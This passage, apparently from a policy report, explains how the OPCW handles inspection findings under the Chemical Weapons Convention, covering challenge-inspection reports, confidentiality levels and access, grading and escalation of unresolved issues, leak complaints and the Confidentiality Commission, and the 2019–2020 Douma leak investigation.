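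The company has a copy of the preliminary findings from 2 March, so it can protect itself by collecting drawings and production records early, while the staff still remember what the inspectors asked. If it waits for the final report, it loses nine days.

### Challenge inspections

After a challenge inspection, the inspected state has more say over the final text but less control over who hears the findings first. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* requires the team to send a preliminary report to the Director-General within 72 hours of returning to its main workplace. The Director-General promptly passes it to the requesting state, the inspected state and the Executive Council. The requesting state may already know much of it, because it can send an observer, whom the inspectors must keep informed of their findings and who can contact his or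 her embassy throughout the visit.

The Secretariat must then give the inspected state a draft of the final report within 20 days of the end of the inspection, which it does not do after a routine inspection. The state can identify confidential information unrelated to chemical weapons that it thinks should stay inside the Secretariat. It can also propose changes to the text, which the Secretariat must consider and, "using its own discretion, wherever possible, adopt". The final report is due within 30 days, apparently also counted from the end of the inspection. If so, the state and the Secretariat have as little as ten days in total to propose changes, consider them and finish the text.

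| | Routine inspection | Challenge inspection |
|---|---|---|
| First written findings | The host reviews them on site within 24 hours | The Director-General receives them within 72 hours of the team's return and passes them on |
| Draft of the final report | The host has no right to see one | The host receives one within 20 days |
| Host's proposed changes | The inspectors have no duty to consider them | The Secretariat must consider them and adopt them where possible |

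In the case of the disputed fourth plant, a host could use this procedure to ask the Secretariat to change the "4" to a "3". If the Secretariat refused, the host could also reasonably claim a right to annex its comments. The Convention's general inspection rules apply to challenge inspections unless the special rules for those inspections differ, and the special rules contain nothing about comments.

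The extra influence makes sense because another government has raised a suspicion, and the report goes to the Executive Council even if the inspectors find nothing wrong. A careless sentence could do far more damage than a wrong number in a routine report. American companies may also comment on the final report of a challenge inspection, but the Code of Federal Regulations sets no minimum time for them to do so. Since no state has ever requested a challenge inspection, nobody knows how readily the Secretariat would accept a host's changes.

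## Who sets the secrecy level and which governments can read the report

The inspected state's comments can persuade only people who are allowed to read them. Inspected states generally want few readers, since each additional one could pass a trade secret to a competitor. Other member states would rather judge compliance themselves than rely on the inspectors' conclusions.

The OPCW handles these demands by deciding two things separately: the report's secrecy level, which determines how carefully people must handle it, and who may read it. If a government insists on the highest level, the report is handled more strictly, but the number of readers doesn't necessarily fall.

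Most of the rules are in the OPCW confidentiality policy. The member states adopted it in 1997 at the Conference of the States Parties, the meeting of all members, and last revised it on 30 November 2017. They amended the OPCW's media policy the same day, and that decision records that the Director-General had set up a task force to advise on changes to the confidentiality regime (OPCW, 2017). As of April 2026, the 2017 text was still the latest version on the OPCW's *Confidentiality Commission* web page, which lists documents about secrecy disputes. The only later document there, from November 2022, contains operating procedures for the commission, which settles those disputes.

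### Three levels of damage

How sensitive a piece of information is depends on how much damage its disclosure could do to a state, a company, a person or the treaty itself, and how much advantage it could give somebody else. The policy sets three levels, each with the prefix "OPCW" to avoid confusion with national secrecy markings.

| Level | Effect of unauthorised disclosure | Some of the policy's examples |
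|---|---|---|
| OPCW Restricted | Would be "prejudicial" to the Convention or to the interests of a state, company or person | General reports on verification results; routine confidential letters; less sensitive internal papers |
| OPCW Protected | May cause "substantial damage" to them | Inspection reports; unpublished information about production processes; plans for coming inspections |
| OPCW Highly Protected | Would cause "serious damage" to them | Process flow diagrams; process parameters; site plans and photographs; samples; lists of customers and the quantities sold to each |

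The policy does not define "substantial" or "serious", so people probably rely on the examples, which put a typical inspection report at the middle secrecy level. A report on an ordinary organic chemicals plant gives production in broad ranges. These would interest a competitor but would not be enough to copy the process, whereas a flow diagram with temperatures and pressures might be enough.

The examples are not binding. The policy lists a state's own declarations under all three levels, and the state chooses which one applies. An inspection report can likewise be classified above or below Protected.

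Some of the most sensitive papers never receive an OPCW marking because they stay locked up at the plant, but inspectors must still treat them as Highly Protected while using them. Secrets unrelated to the treaty that reach OPCW headquarters in The Hague by accident also get this level by default.

### Who chooses the level

A state classifies the information it provides. In a supplement to its handbook on declarations, OPCW (2008) called this the state's "ultimate authority". During an inspection, the state can assign an initial secrecy level on the spot, which takes effect immediately.

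For most documents that originate in the Technical Secretariat, the author proposes a secrecy level and the Director-General sets the final one. Inspectors write the inspection report, but if it is based on the inspected state's information, section 10.5 of Part VI of the policy requires them to mark it with the level that the state indicates. If the state's wishes are unclear, they must treat the information as Highly Protected until they have consulted the state.

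The Secretariat has more freedom to raise a document's secrecy level than to lower it. As a rule, a new document must be at least as secret as its most sensitive source, and more secret if the combination reveals more than the parts. For example, a plant's monthly output figures might each look harmless but together show when it runs short of capacity. The Director-General can authorise exceptions to this minimum, but nobody may lower the level of the state's own information without its written consent, even when an inspector has copied that information into a report.

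The UK National Authority tells firms that the plant site must also agree to the classification of the preliminary findings before the team finalises them, and recommends using the same level as the site's declaration. This is sensible because the report repeats the declared figures in its "declared" column, so a lower marking would weaken the protection the company had already obtained for them. The form also has spaces for the classification of each sample and interview, and of any document the team takes away, so the company can raise concerns about individual items.

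The OPCW's policy does not give companies this right, so elsewhere they depend on their government, as they do for comments on the report.

Letting the host choose the secrecy level makes sense because a chemical company knows which details a competitor would pay for, and an inspector might not. But the host has an incentive to mark everything too high, since it gains protection and the Secretariat does most of the extra work. Under the policy, states only "should take into account" the criteria for each level, though they are forbidden to use secrecy to conceal a breach of the treaty. That ban is easier to enforce inside the Secretariat, where staff can read the information, than among other governments, which may not know what has been withheld.

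### How a report becomes less secret

A secrecy level lasts indefinitely unless the state sets an end date when it provides the information. The state can ask for a change later, and the OPCW will make it, though the Director-General may first discuss the consequences with the state.

A government that has received the information, or a senior member of the Secretariat who uses it, may also request a change based on "a clear operational need". For information the state supplied, the request fails without the state's written consent. The Director-General must also review the levels of the Secretariat's own documents from time to time, but needs a state's written consent to declassify any that refer to it, so a state could keep a report secret for decades by not replying.

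Marking each paragraph separately can avoid part of this problem. Normally a whole document carries the level of its most sensitive passage. In the invented case of the disputed fourth plant, suppose the inspected state attaches a plan of the shared tanks and pipes to its comment. Site plans are an example of Highly Protected information, so the plan could raise the whole report above Protected, even though the number of plants is no more sensitive than before. Separate markings, or a confidential annex for the plan, would let the Secretariat handle the number of plants at a lower level.

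The policy permits paragraph marking but does not require it. It does mention the kind of report that such marking could lead to, "a revised version of an inspection report intended for wider distribution" with sensitive material left out. That version could have a lower secrecy level than the original.

### Who can open the file in The Hague

OPCW staff may read confidential information only if their duties require it, whatever their rank. The Director-General decides doubtful cases. For Highly Protected information, the Secretariat must set out each person's access in writing, case by case.

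The inspected state gets at least 30 days' notice before a staff member gains access to confidential information about activities on its territory. For inspectors, the OPCW meets this requirement by notifying the state that it proposes to add them to its list of inspectors. Neither the OPCW confidentiality annex nor the policy gives the state a veto over other staff at this point, but the notice gives it time to object, for instance if it learns that an analyst used to work for a competitor of the inspected company.

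As far as effective verification allows, the Secretariat must also store information under codes, so that the files do not directly identify the plant. This mainly protects databases and loose papers. Someone who opens the report can still identify the plant, because the form for preliminary findings shows its name and code on the same page.

The Secretariat must record who has looked at a confidential item, with the date and time. The rules for copying Highly Protected material are stricter. A senior staff member other than the person making the copies normally has to approve them, and each copy gets a number. If a secret leaks, investigators can start with the people listed in these records.

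A host state cannot check the access records itself. It has to rely on internal audits and on the Director-General's yearly report to the Conference, which must include an estimate of how many confidential items the Secretariat handled and the number of clearances it granted.

### What other governments receive

Member states' right to data on one another's compliance comes from paragraph 2(b) of the confidentiality annex, which requires the Secretariat to provide three kinds routinely:

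- the initial and annual declarations that states submit;
- general reports on the results and effectiveness of verification;
- anything else that the Convention requires the OPCW to supply to all members.

The policy calls this an "unconditional" need to know. Even if a state marks its declaration Highly Protected, the Secretariat must send the other members the information covered by paragraph 2(b), with suitable protection, and the inspected state cannot stop it.

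Individual inspection reports are not on the list. A report on one plant is hardly a "general" report, and under the rules for routine inspections, the final report goes only to the inspected state and the Director-General. Other governments therefore have no automatic right to read these reports, except after a challenge inspection.

A government can still ask for a report for a particular purpose, such as clearing up a doubt about another state's compliance. As a general rule, the Director-General or a designated senior official must then confirm that the government needs the information, and any state that supplied the information or that it concerns must agree. The inspected state can therefore usually refuse to let another government see its report. The same rule applies to members of the Executive Council, since the policy gives no member of any OPCW body an absolute right to confidential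 information.

| Document | What other member states can see | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Routine distribution | Nothing without the declaring state's consent |
| General reports on verification | Routine distribution | General information that does not single out a state |
| Final report of a routine inspection | As a rule, nothing unless the inspected state and the Director-General agree | Nothing without the inspected state's consent |

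Even the routine material may be incomplete. OPCW (2025), in a note about its secure electronic system for member states, gave examples of documents it can send that way. They include an annual Verification Implementation Report and "redacted declarations", which it distributes twice a year with some passages removed for wider circulation. Paragraph 2(b) lists the declarations themselves, so a government that wants to check another state's figures might reasonably ask what the Secretariat has removed and why.

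Under the OPCW's 2008 handbook supplement, a government's accredited representative collected verification documents by appointment, in a particular room at headquarters, with two staff members present. The fax announcing that a document was ready could not mention its title if the title was also confidential. Each member state got one copy of each paper considered at meetings of the OPCW's governing bodies. The electronic system is optional, so governments can still use older arrangements.

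Once a document reaches a foreign ministry, the OPCW depends on that government to protect it. The OPCW's *Opening Statement to the Twenty-Sixth Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2024) calls members' support essential to the integrity of the confidentiality regime. Members must respect a document's secrecy marking and, if asked, explain how they handle the information. In a report on how the regime worked in 2009, the OPCW complained that many states had not met a requirement under the Convention, apparently this duty to explain, and that the Director-General had asked them again. This evidence is old and shows poor paperwork rather than leaks, but it would make a cautious host less willing to let more governments read a report.

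### Release to the public

In OPCW language, "release" means giving information to people or states outside the organisation and outside the member governments' work on the treaty, such as a journalist, a university researcher or a state that has not joined the Convention. Separate rules cover sharing a report with another member state, so a host can agree to that without agreeing to release.

The Director-General can publish most facts about the OPCW as an organisation, and general information about how the treaty is working if it does not relate specifically to any state. The Director-General can publish unclassified information about a particular state only if that state requests it or consents. The handbook supplement confirms that the state's consent is needed even for material it never classified. Removing a report's secrecy marking would not make it public, because the policy requires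 separate approval for release.

One government used this control to ask the OPCW to treat even its country's name as Highly Protected, so the OPCW called the country "A State Party" in its public summary of verification in 2017 (OPCW, 2018). The OPCW does discuss some countries by name in public, and its annual report for 2024 included sections on Syria and on a technical assistance visit to Ukraine (OPCW, 2025).

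The OPCW can also share confidential information with a limited outside audience, for example when the Executive Council brings a serious matter to the United Nations Security Council. It can attach conditions, such as showing a document on a screen during a meeting without handing out copies.

The policy is unclear about what happens if the state concerned objects to such a release. One paragraph allows the Conference or the Executive Council to decide when the state has not consented. Another requires the Director-General to obtain the state's written consent while preparing the proposal, but says a state must not withhold consent to avoid its treaty obligations. A government accused of a violation would probably rely on the consent requirement, while its accusers would probably argue that it was withholding consent to avoid those obligations.

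### Whether summaries are enough

Companies and their governments can argue that summaries are enough for other states, because the inspectors have already checked the plant and the Executive Council hears about any remaining uncertainties. Sending the full report to every member would reveal the company's confidential information to many governments, some of which own chemical firms. Wider circulation could also make inspections less informative, because a plant manager who expects a competitor's government to read the report will cover more equipment and answer fewer questions.

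The OPCW Secretariat also defended its summaries in the public summary for 2018, repeating an earlier claim that its factual reporting had "further enhanced transparency" and states' assurance of compliance. Better summaries probably help, but the Secretariat is judging its own work.

Other member states can reply that the treaty gives them a stake in compliance too. The US government's *Condition 10(C) Report*, which describes how Washington handles doubts about other countries' compliance, states that the United States uses intelligence to review that compliance independently. If a declaration or an inspection result raises a concern, the United States usually tries diplomacy first and keeps a challenge inspection in reserve. A government needs some detail to decide between these options. Countries without large intelligence services arguably need the inspectors' evidence more than the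 United States does, because they have less information of their own.

The case for summaries is strongest when an inspection finds nothing wrong. If every entry in the "verified" column reads "as declared", the full report would mostly add commercial detail. It would also show sceptics which records the inspectors checked, but a summary could describe those checks without naming suppliers or products.

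Summaries are less convincing when an issue remains unresolved. In 2018, 13 inspections had issues requiring further attention. These could all have been clerical errors, or one could have been an attempt to hide a plant. Another government would want to know which country was involved, what was missing, how the inspectors found it and how the host responded. The confidential annual report to member states may well include some of this information, but paragraph 2(b) does not require that level of detail about each inspection.

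A shortened report on each inspection with an open point would be a reasonable compromise. It could name the country, replace the plant's name with its code, and include the disputed entry and the host's comment, but leave out diagrams and customers. The policy already allows this through its provisions on paragraph marking and revised versions, though the inspected state would normally have to agree. Shortened reports would work best for countries with large chemical industries, because if a country had only one or two declared plants, anyone who had read the declarations could guess which plant the report described.

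## How disagreements over the findings are settled

If the inspectors and the inspected state still disagree when the final report comes out, the next step depends mainly on how serious the inspectors consider the unresolved point. They give it one of three grades, and only the highest always obliges the Director-General to raise it with the state again.

### The three grades

The UK National Authority explains the grades to British firms with examples of each. The mildest, "gather further information", is very common. It applies when, for example, a company has given an out-of-date address, a previous owner's name or the wrong product code. The company can correct the error in its next declaration.

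An issue requiring further attention needs a faster response. Such an issue can arise when a plant has worked with a listed chemical that it did not declare, or when its declared production is considerably wrong. The company and its National Authority then have to act, for example by correcting and resubmitting the declaration.

An uncertainty is a point the inspectors could not confirm. It can arise because a company lacks or withholds the records needed for a mass balance, or because the inspectors did not see enough of the site to confirm that nobody there was making Schedule 1 chemicals. The state then has to satisfy the Director-General on that point.

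The two higher grades differ mainly in how much the inspectors know. If a plant declared 300 tonnes and its records show 900, the inspectors know the right figure and the state can correct the declaration. If the records are missing, nobody could check a new declaration either. A company that openly shows inspectors a large error may therefore get a milder grade than an honest company that lost its files in a flood. This is hard on the second company, but missing files could also hide a diversion of chemicals to a weapons programme.

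Of the three grades, only uncertainty appears in the Convention's general inspection rules, and the other two come from OPCW practice. According to OPCW (2025), the Secretariat revised its report templates again in 2024, so the current forms may list these grades differently.

### From the plant to the Executive Council

Paragraphs 51, 64 and 65 of the Chemical Weapons Convention's general inspection rules set out how a doubt moves upward.

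| Step | What starts it | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarification on site (paragraph 51) | The inspectors find something ambiguous | The inspectors ask and the state's representative answers | Before the inspection ends |
| Notice to the Secretariat (paragraph 51) | The ambiguity remains | The inspectors | "Immediately" |
| Approach to the state (paragraph 64) | The report contains uncertainties, or the National Authority cooperated poorly | The Director-General | None |
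| Referral to the Executive Council (paragraph 65) | The uncertainties cannot be removed, or the facts suggest a breach | The Director-General | "Without delay" |

Clarification on site is the only step with a firm deadline, because most industry inspections last no more than 24 or 96 hours. The two sides can agree to extend the visit, for example if the only manager who understands the accounts is away until morning. If the question concerns a building or a piece of equipment, the inspectors can ask for a photograph of it. Paragraph 51 does not specify how the Secretariat should handle a notice that an ambiguity remains, but the notice puts the problem on record before supervisors discuss how to grade it.

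Under paragraph 64, the Director-General must ask the state for clarification if a report contains an uncertainty, or if cooperation between the National Authority and the inspectors fell below "the standards required". The general inspection rules do not define those standards, so the Director-General has some discretion in judging cooperation. A government that stopped its plant's staff from answering questions could be asked for clarification even if every production figure was right. There is no deadline for the Director-General's request or the state's reply.

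An issue requiring further attention does not by itself trigger either paragraph. If the state in the invented fourth-plant case refuses to amend its declaration, the Secretariat can keep asking and the next inspection team can look again, but the general inspection rules set no deadline for an answer. The Director-General would have to inform the Executive Council only if the facts suggested a breach of the treaty, and a disagreement about how to count one building hardly suggests one.

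Suppose instead that the company had kept the inspectors out of the new building. The inspectors could not have ruled out Schedule 1 production there, so they would probably have recorded an uncertainty. The Director-General would have to approach the state, which might offer drawings, purchase records or another visit. If none of these removed the doubt, the matter would go to the Council.

Paragraph 65 does not specify who decides that an uncertainty "cannot be removed". Presumably the Director-General does, since he or she has to inform the Council. The requirement to do so "without delay" is therefore weaker than it sounds, because the Director-General can exchange letters with the state for a long time before concluding that the uncertainty cannot be removed.

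Facts that suggest a breach can go to the Council even if the inspectors recorded no uncertainty and the Director-General has not asked for clarification. For example, if inspectors found a working sarin production line, the facts would already be clear enough.

Some flexibility is justified because an honest company may need weeks to recover old invoices, and a premature referral would embarrass its government needlessly. But a government that is hiding something could use an open-ended exchange to stall. A default limit of perhaps 60 days, which the Director-General could extend with written reasons, would give honest companies time and make stalling easier to see.

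### Whether anyone neutral decides

An annexed comment is most useful early in this process because it reaches the Director-General with the report, before the Director-General approaches the state. A comment that explains the missing figures might answer most of the questions in advance, but the Director-General must still ask about any uncertainty. Paragraph 65 requires the Director-General to inform the Council but does not require forwarding the comment, so a state that wants the Council to hear its side should be ready to present it there.

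The Convention's general inspection rules provide no judge or independent panel to rule on contested facts. The Director-General leads the organisation whose inspectors wrote the finding. The Executive Council is made up of governments, some of which will be allies or rivals of the inspected state. The Confidentiality Commission deals only with secrecy, so it would not settle a factual dispute such as how many plants a site has.

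Laboratory analysis is the nearest thing to a neutral check. When inspectors send samples away from the site, at least two laboratories designated by the OPCW must analyse them, and the inspected state can test its own portion. At the end of 2024, 30 laboratories in 25 countries were designated for environmental samples. Matching results from two laboratories would be strong evidence that a residue contains a banned chemical.

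However, this check applies to few disputes. Laboratory analysis cannot establish whether a building is a separate plant or whether a lost ledger ever existed. Sampling of any kind is also rare at industrial sites. According to OPCW figures, sampling and analysis took place at 6 of the 200 industry inspections in 2024 and at none in 2021 or 2022. The UK National Authority expects inspectors to remove samples for analysis at a designated laboratory only as a last resort.

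The lack of a neutral judge hardly matters when the dispute is over an address or product code, since a tribunal would cost far more than the error. It matters much more if an uncertainty leads other governments to suspect a weapons programme, because the accused state would then be arguing about facts in front of a political body.

### When a file closes

The file on a British inspection normally closes when the report goes to the Director-General. Neither the British guide nor the general inspection rules set a closing date if an issue remains open. The OPCW's annual report for 2024 does not give the average time industry files stay open, so outsiders can't tell whether a typical correction takes a month or several years.

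The same report shows that questions can stay open for years outside routine industry inspection. In November 2018, inspectors detected a Schedule 2 chemical at Barzah, a Syrian government research site that the OPCW inspects under a special decision of the Executive Council. The Secretariat pursued the matter mostly by letter. When inspectors raised it again in November 2024, they still received no new technical information that would let them close it. The Secretariat has also raised 26 issues about Syria's declarations since 2014, and it considered only seven of them resolved by the end of 2024.

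Syria's case shows that the OPCW will keep a question open for years when a government does not answer it, and that doing so may not produce an answer. Syria had a chemical weapons programme, so its case is a poor guide to how long a pesticide plant would take to correct a form.

### What the public figures show

The OPCW publishes yearly totals for industry inspections. The table uses OPCW (2016) for 2015, OPCW (2017) for 2016, the OPCW summary for 2017, OPCW's *Summary of Verification Activities in 2018* (2019) and the annual report for 2024.

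| Year | Industry inspections | Inspections with issues requiring further attention | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 241 | 10 | 4.1% |
| 2016 | 241 | 19 | 7.9% |
| 2017 | 241 | 23 | 9.5% |
| 2018 | 241 | 13 | 5.4% |
| 2024 | 200 | 11 | 5.5% |

The OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections in 2019. The number fell to about 80 a year in 2020 and 2021, during the pandemic, then rose to 160 in 2022 and 196 in 2023.

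Inspectors recorded no uncertainties in 2024. They recommended including further information in future declarations at 108 of the 200 inspections. Three visits were to sites that were not open to inspection, because of errors in their declarations. For each year from 2015 to 2018, the OPCW reported that it had met its inspection aims everywhere. This probably means there were no uncertainties in those years either, since a team that cannot confirm what it came to verify has missed one of its aims.

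One year without an uncertainty is weak evidence that uncertainties are rare. If one inspection in 100 produced an uncertainty on average, a year with 200 inspections would still have about a one-in-seven chance of having none. The reports for 2015 to 2018, which cover 964 inspections, make such a high rate much less likely.

The inspections also cover a small part of the industry. In 2024 the OPCW visited 39 per cent of the Schedule 1 facilities open to inspection, 18 per cent of the Schedule 2 sites, and about 3 per cent each of Schedule 3 sites and other chemical production facilities. At that pace, inspectors would need more than 30 years to visit all the other chemical production facilities once.

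Errors are far more common in declarations of trade between countries, which the Secretariat can compare without a visit. For 2023, states declared 807 transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals above the reporting threshold, and 567 of them showed discrepancies. Many may have innocent causes, such as a shipment that left one country in December and reached another in January. Still, a low count of serious inspection findings does not mean that states' paperwork is accurate.

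Because the inspection reports are secret, outsiders cannot check the details behind the totals. An inspection counts once whether it produced one issue or five, and the 2024 report does not give the number of reports to which states annexed objections. The number of inspections with such issues fell from 23 in 2017 to 13 in 2018, which could reflect better declarations, a different selection of sites or more lenient grading.

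The figures also cannot count successful deception. If a plant fooled the inspectors completely, its report would look like an honest plant's report.

### Why uncertainties are so rare

Uncertainties may be rare because most companies comply and most governments cooperate, which would be reassuring. British officials call uncertainties "very rare" and attribute smooth inspections largely to their own experience and the companies' preparation. They are partly praising themselves, but the explanation is plausible because an ordinary company gains nothing by hiding its invoices from inspectors. Inspectors also suggested improvements at more than half of the inspections in 2024, which shows they are willing to write down flaws.

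Teams and hosts may also settle the awkward points before they sign. A company will accept advice about its next declaration without much argument, but its government has strong reason to contest an issue being graded as an uncertainty. It can do so at the debriefing, where the team leader may warn the host orally that a pending issue could receive that grade.

Settling a point before signing can be proper. Paragraph 51 requires the state to clear up ambiguities during the inspection, and if the site manager responds to a warning by finding a missing production log in the archive, the doubt has been resolved for a good reason. It would be worrying if a tired team accepted a vague explanation, or avoided a quarrel by calling a gap in the records an "issue requiring further attention". None of these outcomes would add to the published count of uncertainties.

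To help distinguish between these explanations, the Secretariat could compare the daily situation reports, and the notices that paragraph 51 requires, with the findings that both sides later signed. If a doubt appears in a daily report but not in the signed findings, the table of records reviewed should list a document that resolved it. If doubts often disappear without a new document, the inspectors are probably giving way to the inspected state. Earlier drafts of the findings would help too, if the Secretariat keeps them.

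Comparing inspections could also help explain the low count. If the cause is good compliance, similar plants should receive similar grades whichever officials escort the team. If some governments' plants receive much better grades than their records justify, pressure from the host is a more likely cause. Repeat visits offer another test, because a later team may find a problem that was already visible at the previous inspection.

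An internal auditor could do most of this work without showing any report to another government. The OPCW could then publish how many paragraph 51 notices it received, how many pending issues appeared in signed preliminary findings, and how many of those issues became uncertainties. Other member states would learn much more from these totals than from a zero, and the totals would not identify any plant.

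## How complaints about leaked or mishandled information are settled

A state that believes the OPCW has leaked its secrets can complain under Part IX of the OPCW's confidentiality policy. This procedure is separate from the one for disputed findings. In the invented case of the disputed fourth plant, suppose a rival firm obtains the plan of the shared tanks and pipes, which the inspected state attached to its comment.

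Under the policy, a breach of confidentiality is any unauthorised disclosure of OPCW information, whatever the intention or consequences, so the state can win its complaint without proving that the leak cost anyone money. An analyst who emailed the plan to the rival would have committed a breach. A violation is a failure to follow the handling rules that creates a clear risk of disclosure, even if no outsider ever sees the information. An analyst who left the plan overnight in an unlocked meeting room would probably have committed a violation.

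### From the allegation to the report

The state should make its allegation in writing to the Director-General and, if possible, describe the information, when and where the breach happened, and the damage it expects. The Director-General must then investigate. The Director-General must also investigate without a complaint if specific facts support a reasonable belief that somebody has broken the rules. This matters because a company may never learn that a document has gone missing.

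A company can't lodge a formal allegation. It could presumably send the Director-General evidence, and strong evidence might be enough to start an investigation, but the company would have no right to challenge the result.

The Director-General first checks whether there is a case to answer, meaning enough evidence that a reasonable person could find a violation if the allegation were true. If there isn't, he or she can close the matter, so the duty to investigate guarantees a state's complaint an initial review but not a full inquiry. If there is a case and it affects a state's interests, the Director-General notifies the Executive Council, but may give it details only if that state consents.

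Investigators can examine documents, interview OPCW staff and ask other governments how they handled the information. They can also consult company representatives whom a state nominates. This is probably the company's best chance to explain why something like a piping plan is valuable. Investigators may not use coercion. OPCW staff must provide the relevant facts, but member states have to cooperate only "to the extent possible", so a leak from a foreign ministry could be much harder to trace than one from the OPCW's headquarters in The Hague.

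While a complaint is being settled, the Director-General can cut off a suspected employee's access to information, stop their pay or, in a serious case, suspend them. If the suspect is a government, the Director-General can propose protective measures, but the Executive Council decides on them.

The Director-General then prepares the report in two versions. The full one goes to those directly involved, including the accused employee and the state that complained. Any member state can ask for the reduced one, which leaves out confidential details. If there was a breach, the report should assess how serious it was, based on whether it was deliberate, which obligations the person broke, what damage it did and who gained from it. If there was no breach, the report should clear the accused.

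The policy sets no final deadline for an investigation, but if one lasts more than three months, everyone due to receive the full report, except the people under investigation, should get a progress report. If the delays can't be overcome, the Director-General may end the investigation and ask the Confidentiality Commission to take the case.

### Sanctions, and who pays for the damage

The Director-General must discipline serving staff who break the rules, and they can appeal. People who have already left are harder to punish. The Director-General can:

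- censure them in writing;
- bar them from working for the OPCW again;
- take away financial entitlements, such as those from its provident fund.

Under the OPCW's confidentiality annex, staff sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave. A separate ban on disclosing what they learned at work has no end date, so it still applies to an inspector who joins a chemical company in the sixth year.

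OPCW staff have immunity for what they do in their jobs, so the Director-General must waive it before they can be prosecuted. The Director-General may do this only for a serious breach, when investigators have established who was responsible and the breach has caused damage. A member state should then begin legal proceedings if the Director-General or a state harmed by the breach requests them, but each state decides whether its own law applies. The company could struggle to prove damage, because a rival that copies a process leaves little evidence of what it has gained.

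If an investigation finds that the rival caused a breach or benefited from one, the rival's government may also have to take "appropriate legal action" against it. The government might not be eager to prosecute one of its own exporters.

None of this compensates the company. Paragraph 22 of the confidentiality annex exempts the OPCW from liability for any breach by members of the Technical Secretariat, with no exception for deliberate leaks. The policy leaves compensation to member states, which can make separate arrangements with the OPCW. The company would have to rely on its own government to compensate it voluntarily, or sue the culprit or the rival in a national court, if the law there allows it. An inspector is unlikely to have enough money to compensate the company for the loss of a valuable process.

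Governments have an understandable reason for this rule, since they fund the OPCW and would ultimately pay any damages it owed. But the rule puts the financial risk of a leak on the company, which usually had no choice about the inspection.

### The Confidentiality Commission

A state that asked for an investigation and is dissatisfied with the report can take the case to the Confidentiality Commission. The Commission has 20 members, four from each of the OPCW's five regional groups. The Conference appoints them to two-year terms, and they can serve three in a row.

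Members act in a personal capacity, cannot hold any other OPCW office and must declare conflicts of interest. But governments nominate them, and some are diplomats. In 2018 the members chose a former Romanian ambassador to the Netherlands as chair, according to OPCW (2018). The Permanent Court of Arbitration acts as registry, so the Secretariat does not control the paperwork in a case against itself.

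The Commission can hear disputes over a breach that involves both a member state and the OPCW, disputes between two states that agree to use it, and other confidentiality disputes that the Conference refers to it. The OPCW's *Operating Procedures of the Confidentiality Commission* (2013) set these time limits:

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| The other side answers the written claim | 30 days after receiving it |
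| The chair offers mediation | 21 days after the other side receives the answer |
| The mediator meets both sides | 15 days after they accept the mediator's plan |
| The two sides submit any settlement for certification | 20 days after signing it |
| The Commission issues its final report | 30 days after a hearing ends |

If mediation fails, the Commission can hold a hearing to establish the facts. If both sides agree, it can instead appoint a conciliation panel of five, with each side nominating one member. Each side must prove the facts it relies on, which would be difficult for a state when the evidence is in the OPCW's access records. The Commission can help by demanding documents or requiring the Director-General to investigate further. It may also hear a third party with a "substantial interest", so a company could present its case if the Commission agreed.

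The final report covers whether a breach occurred, who was responsible and how much damage it did, and recommends a remedy. The report is not binding, so if the Commission recommended that the OPCW compensate the state for the stolen plan, the OPCW could decline and cite paragraph 22.

The Commission can make a binding decision if two states agree to arbitration. Its procedures also name arbitration rules for disputes between states and international organisations, which suggests the drafters thought the OPCW might agree to arbitration too. However, the policy provides for a binding decision only between two states.

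The policy and the procedures also differ on voting. If members can't reach consensus, the policy requires two-thirds of all 20 members, which is 14 votes. The procedures require two-thirds of those present and voting, so ten votes would be enough if 14 members voted. The OPCW's *Amendments to the Operating Procedures of the Confidentiality Commission* (2022) updated cross-references to the policy but left this difference in place.

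Nobody seems to have tested these rules in a real dispute. OPCW (2016) reported that the Confidentiality Commission had "yet to be called upon" since its creation in 1997. In May 2024, members were still practising on a mock case, and the OPCW's Deputy Director-General described them as ready to act "if called upon". A blog's copy of the OPCW's *Twenty Seventh Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2025) describes the Commission's role and current members but mentions no case. The OPCW's list of Commission documents, as of April 2026, contains no case report, but this is weak evidence on its own because the list also omits the Commission's 2022 annual report.

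The lack of cases could mean that the OPCW keeps secrets well, that states prefer to settle such matters quietly, or that they see little point in a long procedure that ends in a recommendation.

### The Douma leaks

One high-stakes investigation shows how the earlier stages work, though it did not concern an industry inspection. In April 2018 the OPCW sent a fact-finding mission to Syria to examine an alleged chemical attack in the town of Douma. The United States, Britain and France had blamed the Syrian government and launched airstrikes. Al-Bab's *Leaked OPCW documents* (2019) recounts that the mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon, and thought the gas might have come from two cylinders found at the scene. Syria and Russia rejected the findings.

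In May 2019 an internal engineering assessment of the cylinders appeared on the website of a group critical of the OPCW. According to the assessment, the cylinders had more probably been placed by hand than dropped from aircraft. WikiLeaks published an internal email that November and five more documents in December.

In July 2019, the Director-General opened an investigation on his own initiative and put his deputy, Odette Melono, in charge. Melono (2020), in *Opening Remarks by the OPCW Deputy Director-General at the Briefing*, told member states that two outside investigators had assisted her. They interviewed 29 people. The results are in the OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020), which calls the two suspects Inspectors A and B.

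According to the OPCW, Inspector A had a minor supporting role in the Douma investigation. After the mission's leader told him not to contact outsiders, he recruited university professors to help with his assessment and led them to believe the OPCW had officially engaged them. He later got written permission to work with a university, but the OPCW says he obtained it by misleading a senior official. He gave the professors a USB drive that he said held only public material, but the investigators found Highly Protected documents and images on it. He also showed the assessment to at least seven colleagues who had no need to see it.

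Inspector B left the OPCW in August 2018 but kept discussing Highly Protected information about the case with staff there. The report concludes that both men deliberately committed serious breaches, but that there was not enough evidence to find that either had passed the assessment to the website.

The two inspectors' account is largely missing because neither gave evidence. Inspector A refused, and Inspector B would review the draft report only on conditions that the OPCW considered contrary to its procedures. The published report does not specify those conditions, but it records that Inspector B wrote to the Director-General to challenge the final Douma findings and that Inspector A was glad his information had finally become public. Ian Henderson's complaint at the United Nations concerned the same findings.

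The OPCW replied that the two men had not seen most of the evidence, because the mission did most of its analysis after they had stopped working on it. It added that Inspector B had agreed in writing to the interim report, despite some early concerns. Al-Bab, which is sceptical of the leakers, notes that four of the six documents published by WikiLeaks concerned that interim report. iNFOnews reported that Fernando Arias, the Director-General, called the men "individuals who could not accept that their views were not backed by evidence".

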